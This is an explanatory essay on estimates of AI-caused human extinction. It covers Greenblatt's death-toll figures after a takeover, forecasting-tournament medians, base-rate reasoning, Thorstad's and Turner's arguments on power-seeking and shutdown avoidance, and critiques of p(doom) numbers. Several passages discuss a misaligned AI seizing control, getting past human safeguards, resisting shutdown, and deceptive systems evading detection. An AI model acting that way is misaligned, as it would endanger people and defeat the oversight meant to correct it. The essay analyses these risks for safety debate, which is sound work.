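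Greenblatt expects most of the danger to come from industrial growth. An AI system in full control would probably expand its industry until the Earth was uninhabitable, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless it had some motivation to protect people. He puts the chance of at least a slight motivation at 85%, and the chance that a slight motivation would fail to save people at 20%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%, which he rounds to a 70% chance that people are protected. He then adjusts for the possibility that the AI's motivation is much stronger than slight, or that it doesn't pursue rapid growth. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

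An AI with a slight motivation to spare humanity might still not act on it. It might be impatient and see even a month's delay as a large loss, or several AI systems might be racing one another, as Christiano feared. A superintelligence might also simply neglect to save humanity, as people and organisations often neglect tiny priorities that would take little effort but are unrelated to their other work.

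| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the extinction cases |
| The AI wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the extinction cases |
| The takeover itself, and failed attempts before it | 5%, if industry has not caused extinction | About 25% of people on average, if industry has not caused extinction |
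| Combined | About 25% | About 50% of all people die on average |

Everyone dies in the 25% of takeovers that end in extinction, and Greenblatt thinks about 35% of people die on average in the other 75%. The average death toll across all takeovers is therefore 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about 51% of people. At today's population, that is more than four billion deaths, about half of them in takeovers that leave survivors.

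These figures depend partly on how strong the AI is. A weaker system would have more reason to kill during a takeover, because it could not otherwise be sure of winning, while a stronger one could win without killing its opponents and might even keep some as allies for a while. But a stronger system would also be better able to transform the planet afterwards.

The estimate depends most heavily on the 85% chance of a slight motivation. One reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put that chance at no more than 10–15%, arguing that developers who managed to make an AI care about humans at all would probably have prevented the takeover. Using 15% instead of 85%, and keeping Greenblatt's 20% failure rate, lowers the chance that people are protected from the AI's industry from 68% to 12%. Greenblatt would therefore expect most people to survive the AI's industry, while the reader would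 expect most to die from it, even though they agree about the physical world and the resources needed to keep people alive.

Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In the comments on Soares's 2023 post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die if it did, which implies a 33% chance of extinction given a takeover. He later added a note lowering the 50% to about 20%. Because his estimates changed this much without any new experiment, they are best treated as a rough guide to one careful person's opinion.

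### Survival on terms nobody would choose

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that cared slightly about people might still do terrible things to them. They say an agent rarely acts on one preference alone. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might change us in similar ways, to suit tastes we don't share.

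Even an AI's preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the moral standards of the 2020s, or move their minds onto a small computer where whoever first learned to control the system would become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples rather than predictions, and they still mainly expect that the AI would not care about people at all.

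*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful about how survivors would live. It argues that humans mistreat farm animals because they want something from them, but a mature superintelligence would need nothing from people. If it cared enough to keep people alive, it could easily give them good lives. The essay compares this to humans discovering a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most people would not want to destroy if leaving it alone was safe and took few resources. Humanity would survive and perhaps flourish, but would permanently lose nearly all the resources it might otherwise have had.

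A commenter replied that this outcome requires the AI to value people within a narrow range. If it valued them slightly less, they would die out, and if it valued them slightly more, it might share real power with them. Another commenter repeated Yudkowsky's comparison between a superintelligence leaving the Earth its sunlight and a billionaire giving away a few dollars. The sacrifice might be just as small for the superintelligence, but billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who would like them. The essay's author answered that humanity as a whole is much more conspicuous than any one stranger asking for money.

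Sparing people would probably take little of an AI's resources, which is a good reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain after a takeover, but not a reason to think survivors would be free or happy. Estimates of extinction risk also depend on what counts as survival. Soares would count the replacement of humanity with an edited copy as death, and so would Greenblatt if the AI changed people drastically without their informed consent. Someone who counted the edited people as survivors could agree with either of them about what would happen and still report a lower chance of extinction.

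### What the tournament's forecasts imply

Greenblatt's 25% assumes a takeover, but the 2022 tournament's forecasts allow a similar calculation for AI disasters of any kind. The AI experts' medians for 2100 were 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe. Dividing the first by the second suggests about a 25% chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%, which gives about 18%. On this reading, both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors.

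Hadshar also gives medians for earlier dates and for the 20% of each group who best predicted other forecasters' answers. The table shows the extinction median divided by the catastrophe median for each.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| Best-scoring fifth of AI experts | 1% | 16% | 8% |
| Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters | 10% | 0.4% | 5% |

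In both full groups the ratio rises with time, which makes sense if people expected later AI systems to be more capable of killing everyone. The superforecasters also seem to have thought an AI catastrophe unusually likely to end in extinction. Their medians for nuclear war by 2100 were 4% for a catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction, a ratio of about 2%. They considered a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but thought an AI catastrophe, if it happened, was roughly ten times as likely to kill everyone.

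Alexander suggests three ways forecasters might have imagined AI killing many people but not all. Humans could fight a war against AI and win. An AI with no aims of its own could help terrorists make a weapon and then not try to kill the survivors. Or AI could defeat humanity and let some people live. The survivors would still be in charge of the world after the first two, but not after the third.

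These ratios are only a rough guide, because a ratio of medians can differ from every individual's own ratio. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 4% and of extinction at 3%, a second says 10% and 0.5%, and a third says 50% and 5%. The medians are 10% and 3%, which gives a ratio of 30%, but the three people's own ratios are 75%, 5% and 10%. It would be better to calculate each person's ratio first and then take the median, which here is 10%.

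Also, only about 30 experts answered these questions, and the 95% confidence interval for their extinction median ran from 0.49% to 10%. Dividing those limits by 12% gives a range of 4% to 83%. The best-scoring fifth of the experts was five people, so the fall from 16% to 8% between 2050 and 2100 is probably not evidence about AI.

The ratios also leave out any extinction that comes after the deadline, even if a catastrophe before the deadline caused it.

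The match between the experts' ratio and Greenblatt's 25% is also a coincidence. His figure applies only after misaligned AI has taken over, while the tournament's catastrophes include wars and attacks in which people use AI against one another.

### When survivors die out later

A disaster that leaves survivors can still lead to extinction. RAND researchers warned that a small population living through the collapse of society would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The risk of extinction could therefore be high even if enough people survived to rebuild. If the survivors had a 1% chance of dying out each year, they would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century. But if that annual risk fell quickly as they recovered, most of the danger would disappear.

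Survivors who had lost control to an AI system might have plenty of food and medicine, but they would depend on the system continuing to let them live. Its goals might change after two hundred years, or it might need the Earth for something else. People who had lost their industry but kept their freedom could at least try to rebuild.

Extinction might not require anyone to be killed. Greenblatt's 2023 estimates excluded the possibility that an AI would let everyone live out a normal lifespan but not allow human civilisation to continue beyond that. In that future, nobody would die early, but humanity would be gone in about a century. An author comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a different case, in which a superintelligence kills everyone alive and later recreates humanity from genetic data and the internet's archives. It isn't clear whether that would count as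 extinction.

Forecasters handle this by setting a time limit, which can determine whether an extinction counts. Greenblatt's 2025 estimate includes any extinction that happens within 300 years of a takeover and because of it. The tournament's main question covered only extinction by 2100. If AI took over in 2090 and the last human died as a result in 2150, only Greenblatt's estimate would include the extinction.

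In the tournament's follow-up questionnaire, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction, assuming AGI by 2070, at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%. The superforecasters may have been thinking of survivors dying out slowly or of new disasters after 2100, but we can't tell which from their answers.

### When the difference matters

For people who would be killed either way, it makes little difference whether a few thousand strangers survive. Survival matters morally mainly because, if the survivors recover, many more generations could follow. Someone who cares a great deal about those generations will regard extinction as far worse than the death of 99% of humanity.

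Soares told Christiano that he had spent little time on whether humanity might end up in an alien zoo, because he cares mainly about making the whole future of the universe wonderful, and a takeover would ruin that either way. Another commenter replied that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed, so anyone warning them of near-certain death should be sure it is true. Soares doubted that people would still feel that way after thinking about it. The commenter has the better case about public warnings. Anyone who believes a takeover would probably leave billions of people alive but powerless should say so and let others decide how bad that is.

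The distinction also affects which precautions are worth taking. Food stores, shelters and isolated refuges could help people survive and recover from a war or an engineered disease. They would be almost useless against an AI system that controlled the whole planet and put it to another use. Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics, all of which would also reduce dangers unrelated to AI. Greenblatt adds that measures which don't stop a takeover in the long run might still save many lives by preventing failed attempts along the way.

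The chance of survival matters most to someone deciding whether AI's benefits are worth the risk. Someone hoping superintelligence would cure their fatal illness might accept a 5% chance of it killing them, but not a 50% chance. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits, and he considers extinction too uncertain to justify giving them up. The Existential Risk Observatory calls waiting to see what happens "quite irresponsible", partly because it thinks humans could lose control of AI long before anyone could kill everyone.

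The difference matters much less for the work of preventing a takeover. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Greenblatt likewise thinks that moving from a 10% to a 90% chance of extinction after a takeover should usually change little about what people do. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, Greenblatt's estimate implies a 2.5% chance of extinction by that route, while a 95% chance that a takeover kills everyone would imply 9.5%. Those results differ by almost a factor of four, but the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report differed by a factor of millions over the chance of disaster.

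In September 2026, Christiano warned that most people could die, a less extreme outcome than the death of everyone that Hubinger warned about. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* still called for developers to strengthen their safety measures, slowing down where necessary, and for governments to coordinate at home and internationally.

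## The case that extinction by AI is very unlikely

Yann LeCun considers any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess, according to Axios, but he calls doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their median estimate for extinction by AI was still only 0.38%.

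Someone can put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% without disputing what would happen after a takeover. If Greenblatt is right that a takeover has a 25% chance of killing everyone, the chance of a takeover only has to be under 4%. Most sceptics therefore focus on why a takeover, or any other disaster on that scale, would not happen.

### Nothing like it has happened before

Good forecasters often begin with a base rate, meaning how often events of a similar kind have happened, and then adjust it for whatever is different this time. For human extinction the count is zero. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, and no plague, ice age or invention has finished it off. A simple formula called Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next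 trial at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries. Given that record, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1/3,002, or about 0.03%. A forecaster who starts from this estimate would have to raise it about thirtyfold to reach 1%.

Some of the tournament's sceptics reasoned in a similar way. One team that Hadshar quotes thought the killing of nearly everyone was very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". In an account of the tournament quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, recalls other sceptics bringing up inventions such as the internet, which did less for economic growth than people had predicted. They took this as a reason to doubt whoever predicts the biggest effects from a new technology.

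The superforecasters' estimate for AI already includes a large upward adjustment from the base rate because AI is new. Their median for extinction by 2100 from non-human causes, such as asteroid impacts, was 0.0043%, and their figure for AI was nearly ninety times higher.

The size of that adjustment is hard to judge because the base rate depends on what we count. If we start in 1945, when people first used nuclear weapons, which might one day threaten civilisation, 81 years have passed without an extinction. After n years without one, Laplace's rule puts the chance of extinction during the next m years at m/(n + m + 1), which for the 74 years to 2100 is 74/156, or 47%. This figure isn't credible. It is high mainly because the rule assumes almost no prior knowledge, and 81 years is too short to correct for that. But the 0.03% comes from the same rule, and it is low mainly because almost all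 of those 3,000 centuries passed before anyone could build anything so dangerous.

Unlike an asteroid, advanced AI could plan, copy itself and learn from failed attempts. Someone who compared superintelligence to the arrival of a more capable species, rather than to electricity, might point to the moa, a giant flightless bird that people wiped out within a few centuries of reaching New Zealand. The base rate of extinction from past centuries is a good reason to demand strong evidence before accepting a risk estimate like 50%, but it doesn't show how dangerous agents cleverer than people would be, because there weren't any in those centuries.

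### What an AI system would have to want and do

An AI system would not deliberately kill everyone or take over the world without a goal that made this worthwhile. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that nobody has shown that AI systems are likely to have such a goal. As a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, he put the overall danger at one in five million.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many agents would therefore seek power. The argument for catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that many agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with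 it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Very few people want to rule the world, and most of those who don't have reasons other than expecting to fail.

Misalignment alone is not enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered humanity, or care so much about something else that it considered doing so worthwhile.

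The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test more drugs. Real systems have made smaller mistakes of the same type. One agent that learned to open chests with keys in a game began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples often involve very simple systems, whereas a language model has learned from text on nearly every subject and understands what people mean. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with Russell's goal, and asked whether it would infect everyone. It refused and explained why that would be wrong.

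That conversation is weak evidence about the systems people fear. GPT-4o could explain what was wrong with the plan, but an AI system could give the same explanation and still carry the plan out. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues studied an agent that moves between the states of a simplified world. They showed that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning rewards to those states favour keeping options open. Switching the agent off leaves it stuck in a single state, so most ways of assigning rewards also favour avoiding shutdown.

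Thorstad responds with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Engineers replace the "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The same method of counting implies that most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland. If they would, engineers could solve the problem by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Thorstad is inclined to doubt that they would, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what an intelligent agent will do.

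Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, had already defended part of the claim against Thorstad's earlier work. He finds that power, on several definitions, would help an agent achieve most randomly generated goals. In many situations, however, we cannot tell which option gives the agent more power without knowing its goals, so the finding does not help predict its behaviour. The finding is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

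A superintelligence might be in that position, so the comparison with an ordinary person and a bank is less comforting. But developers do not choose goals at random, and Tarsney is unsure whether alignment will be hard. Thorstad's criticism is therefore a good reason to reject near-certainty of disaster. An estimate of one in five million needs much more support, because a gap in the argument for power-seeking is not evidence that AI systems won't seek power.

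An AI system that wanted power would still have to overcome human safeguards to get it. Some of the tournament's teams doubted that anyone would let AI control nuclear weapons. One team pointed out that nuclear warfare involves unavoidable delays, so an AI system's faster decisions would add risk without any benefit. Others expected people to keep a human involved in dangerous decisions, or to use some AI systems as a check on others. To kill everyone, the system would have to get past all of these defences, and probably several armies, and then reach people in remote places.

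Suppose an AI system faces five obstacles to causing extinction and has a 30% chance of overcoming each one, given that it has overcome the earlier ones. Its chance of overcoming all five is about 0.24%. Any stage that killed large numbers of people would also alert everyone else, so the system might have to defeat people who know they are under attack. One team thought forecasters tend to underestimate defence when they are very uncertain and have no base rate.

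The objections to Carlsmith's long chain of premises apply here too, because a system clever enough to overcome one obstacle is more likely to overcome the next. It might also choose a plan with no visible early stages. Worried forecasters added that people might not react quickly enough, and that armed forces might bring AI into nuclear decisions in order to respond faster to a suspected attack.

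### Why institutions slow AI down

An AI system can have a skill without having the power to use it. It might know how to run an electricity grid, for example, but it can't do so until somebody connects it to one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that this sort of connection takes decades, because although researchers may invent new methods quickly, companies then have to turn them into products and people have to change how they work.

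Their main precedent is electricity, which barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently before electric power made much difference. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

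Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero taught itself in a few hours to play chess better than any human, because it could play against itself and losing harmed no one. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each round of learning had to happen safely on real roads. Hospitals also found that a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in practice after doing well in the developer's own tests.

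AI has improved a great deal since Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

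The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, expressed a similar view. He said that of the jobs that existed in 2022, AI could not yet do any from start to finish without supervision, not even a translator's.

None of this is a forecast below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had not tried to put probabilities on their predictions, and the 2026 article gives no probability of extinction either. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, though it might also show that the risk is above zero.

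Slow adoption also protects people from some dangers more than others. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system, but a small group planning to release a disease would not wait for approval. An AI company can use its own systems to improve the next ones long before most businesses have changed how they work. The 2025 essay leaves out military AI because much of it is secret and it would need a separate analysis. That omission is understandable in an essay about technology and society, but it is a serious gap in any argument that AI won't kill everyone, since armed forces control most weapons.

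Slow adoption matters less over a century than over a decade. If AI took forty years to spread through the economy, as electricity did, the process would be complete by the late 2060s, with more than half of the next hundred years still to come. The superforecasters' median forecasts fit this pattern, with the chance of extinction by AI at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. More than nine-tenths of that risk falls after 2050. Slow adoption can keep the risk low after AI has spread only if people use the extra time to make AI safer.

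### Fixing systems that misbehave

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to use the time well, because unreliable products fail. In a famous thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine a simpler case, a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it before it got the chance to run a factory or take over the world.

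The history of self-driving cars gives this argument some support. Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results and lost its licence, which helped Waymo pull ahead. Uber was notoriously lax about safety and had to sell its self-driving business. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to these outcomes. In older industries such as mining and meatpacking, companies competed by cutting corners until regulators made them bear the costs of poor safety.

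Some of the tournament's teams made similar predictions. One expected governments to regulate AI if it became dangerous, and another thought that the countries where most AI researchers want to live could pass laws directing their work towards safer projects. Others expected AI safety research to keep growing and produce breakthroughs.

People could greatly reduce the risk of extinction by learning from dangerous AI systems that fail to kill everyone. If developers build a hundred dangerous systems over the next century, each with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the overall chance of extinction is about 9.5%. But if people respond to each system that fails to kill everyone by improving their defences enough to halve the danger from the next one, the overall chance falls to about 0.2%, even if developers go on building such systems forever. A forecaster who expects many dangerous systems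 but still puts the chance of extinction below 1% is therefore relying heavily on people to learn from earlier ones.

To learn from a failure, people have to survive it, notice it and respond. A car crash usually meets these conditions, but a deceptive AI system might not reveal the problem until it was too late to fix. If developers remove every dangerous system they detect, the remaining systems will be either safe or good at avoiding detection.

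Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and strengthen the infrastructure that a hostile system might attack. This plan is reasonable for systems that humans and their tools can understand, but less convincing for a superintelligence, a concept that Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent as usually described.

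Even a clear warning may not change anyone's behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have been slow to deal with social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a faulty product than it is after a crash. In September 2026, Axios noted that AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously, but that shareholders and competitors were pushing companies to build more powerful systems quickly.

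Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because policymakers and society have less time to adapt. The sceptics' best argument is that people will correct problems as they appear, so a long series of failures could make people safer. But this supports a low probability of extinction only for someone who expects the early failures to be obvious and companies and governments to act on them, even when that means falling behind a rival.

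### How much of the low figure is doubt about AGI

Some forecasters give low figures because they doubt that AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous. In 2022 several of the tournament's teams noted that experts thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and that earlier predictions of its arrival had been wrong. McCluskey found that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was hype. He guessed that about half of the disagreement he saw over AI's impact came from different views about how powerful it would become this century.

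The tournament's follow-up questionnaire, which asked people to assume AGI by 2070, helps to measure this doubt. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world just as profoundly. They also asked about "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous record. The table gives the median answers of the 78 superforecasters and about two dozen AI experts who took part in the follow-up. The first row shows the same people's answers in the tournament itself, so the superforecasters' figure is 0.225% instead of 0.38%.

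| Forecast of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

If extinction by AI required AGI to arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 22.5% chance of AGI by then (0.225 divided by 1), and the experts' figures about 33%. Dividing medians is only a rough method, but it suggests that assuming AGI by 2070 multiplies the typical superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk by about four.

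Part of that increase may come from the wording, because the follow-up, as Hadshar quotes it, neither defined "extinction" nor named AI as the cause. The answers of 1% and 6% match the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 among superforecasters and experts across all fields, respectively. If many people answered the follow-up literally, assuming AGI may have changed their forecasts much less than the table suggests.

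Doubts about AGI explain even less of the disagreement between the two groups. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption that AGI would be developed, and still six times as high with it. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks most participants in both groups expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about whether it would cause a catastrophe. The organisers likewise concluded that the superforecasters' lower estimates did not come mainly from expecting AI progress to slow down.

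Developments since 2022 point the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, found that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Assuming that AI would surpass very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median superforecaster expected this by 2047, three years earlier than the median expert. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had been among those who most underestimated recent progress.

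Forecasters' estimates of the danger have not clearly risen. When the tournament's organisers contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most did not want to change their answers. The ten superforecasters in METR's pilot gave an intuitive estimate of 0.15% in 2025. Unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot explain every low figure, because the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave his whole argument only a 1% chance. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith writes that he still disagrees with them.

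Someone can therefore expect AGI and still give a figure below 1%. If a superforecaster kept the 1% estimate for extinction given AGI by 2070, but became 90% sure that AGI would arrive by then, their forecast for 2100 would be about 0.9%. But they would also have good reason to reconsider the 1%. The follow-up made no distinction between early and late arrival, yet AGI in 2030 would leave seventy years for something to go wrong before 2100, compared with thirty-one for AGI in 2069. Earlier AGI would also leave less time to prepare. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled when the deadline moved to 2200, so a forecast below 1% for this century may partly reflect an expectation that the danger will come later.

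Although their figures were low, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks.

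## The case that no such probability can be trusted

Some people think nobody should put a probability on AI killing everyone, because nobody has a sound way of producing one. They disagree with both a superforecaster who puts extinction by AI at 0.38% and a pessimist who puts it above 90%, since both accept that the question deserves a percentage. People who decline to give a number may still think the danger is large, just as a doctor facing an unknown disease can refuse to estimate a patient's chance of survival without expecting the patient to live.

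Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" has only his reputation behind it, unlike a forecast of rain, which is based on physics and centuries of records.

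### Past cases, theories and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts. They think all three fail for extinction by AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgement. Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, pointed out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes.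 Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The results of Laplace's rule support their argument, since those results depend heavily on when the count begins.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters have no equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but this assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether people would lose control.

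A record of accurate forecasts does not make such a probability trustworthy either. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe it, because skill with elections is no evidence of skill with aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about extinction by AI. They add that a good record on everyday questions cannot show whether a forecaster habitually rates one-in-a-million risks at 1%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which Tetlock co-wrote before helping to organise the 2022 tournament, called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing usable forecasts of existential risk, partly because forecasters learn too slowly whether they were right.

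Without past cases, a theory or a relevant record, forecasters must rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In that tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons resembled anyone's speculation about superintelligent AI. One was that an AI system might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident. Averaging such answers improves them only if the errors tend to cancel out, which they won't if most forecasters share a bias.

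This is a strong argument against treating 3% as a measurement, but it doesn't make every number equally good. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves have some sense of which numbers are too high. They mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, and they remark that this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic.

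They object to governments using these probabilities to justify burdensome restrictions, not to researchers or companies estimating them. They accept that a unique event can have a probability in principle. But a government that stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, would owe an explanation to everyone who benefits from those models, and citing a forecaster's 10% estimate would not provide one. The essay had not been revised as of June 2026.

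### What a survey of guesses can show

Narayanan and Kapoor are harsher about surveys, and say policymakers should ignore averages of researchers' answers. Some researchers invited to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had similar doubts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already feared doom. He particularly disliked having to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. That objection applies to the survey's general question about long-run outcomes but not to its three questions about extinction or disempowerment, whose median answers were at least as high.

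Other complaints are harder to answer. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen or what the AI could do. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. The survey took about 15 minutes and did not ask them to justify their predictions. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply.

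Katja Grace defends the survey on more modest grounds. People had often said that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax, and the survey showed this was false. AI Impacts concedes in its FAQ that researchers' predictions are often inconsistent and that there is little reason to think they are highly reliable. The median of 5% shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not that the danger is anywhere near 5%.

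### How the wording changes the answer

Even as a record of what someone believes, a percentage may depend on how they were asked for it. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US according to an account Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. When asked to answer in percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

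In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked respondents to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

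The organisers had changed both the answer format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. A request for a percentage may make people think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning deaths may make them think of odds of one in millions. The format can have an effect without any examples. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a risk of "1 in 20" more alarming than one of "5%". Someone who means "possible but very unlikely" might therefore choose a smaller probability when writing it as odds. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving one group tiny percentages as examples and another group odds for everyday events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die.

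The lower answers aren't obviously better. A chance of 1 in 15 million would make human extinction by 2100 fifty times less likely than a given person's death by lightning. It is also about 650 times lower than the superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes alone, which excludes nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. Most of these graduates probably had no settled probability in mind, so their answers depended largely on how the question was asked.

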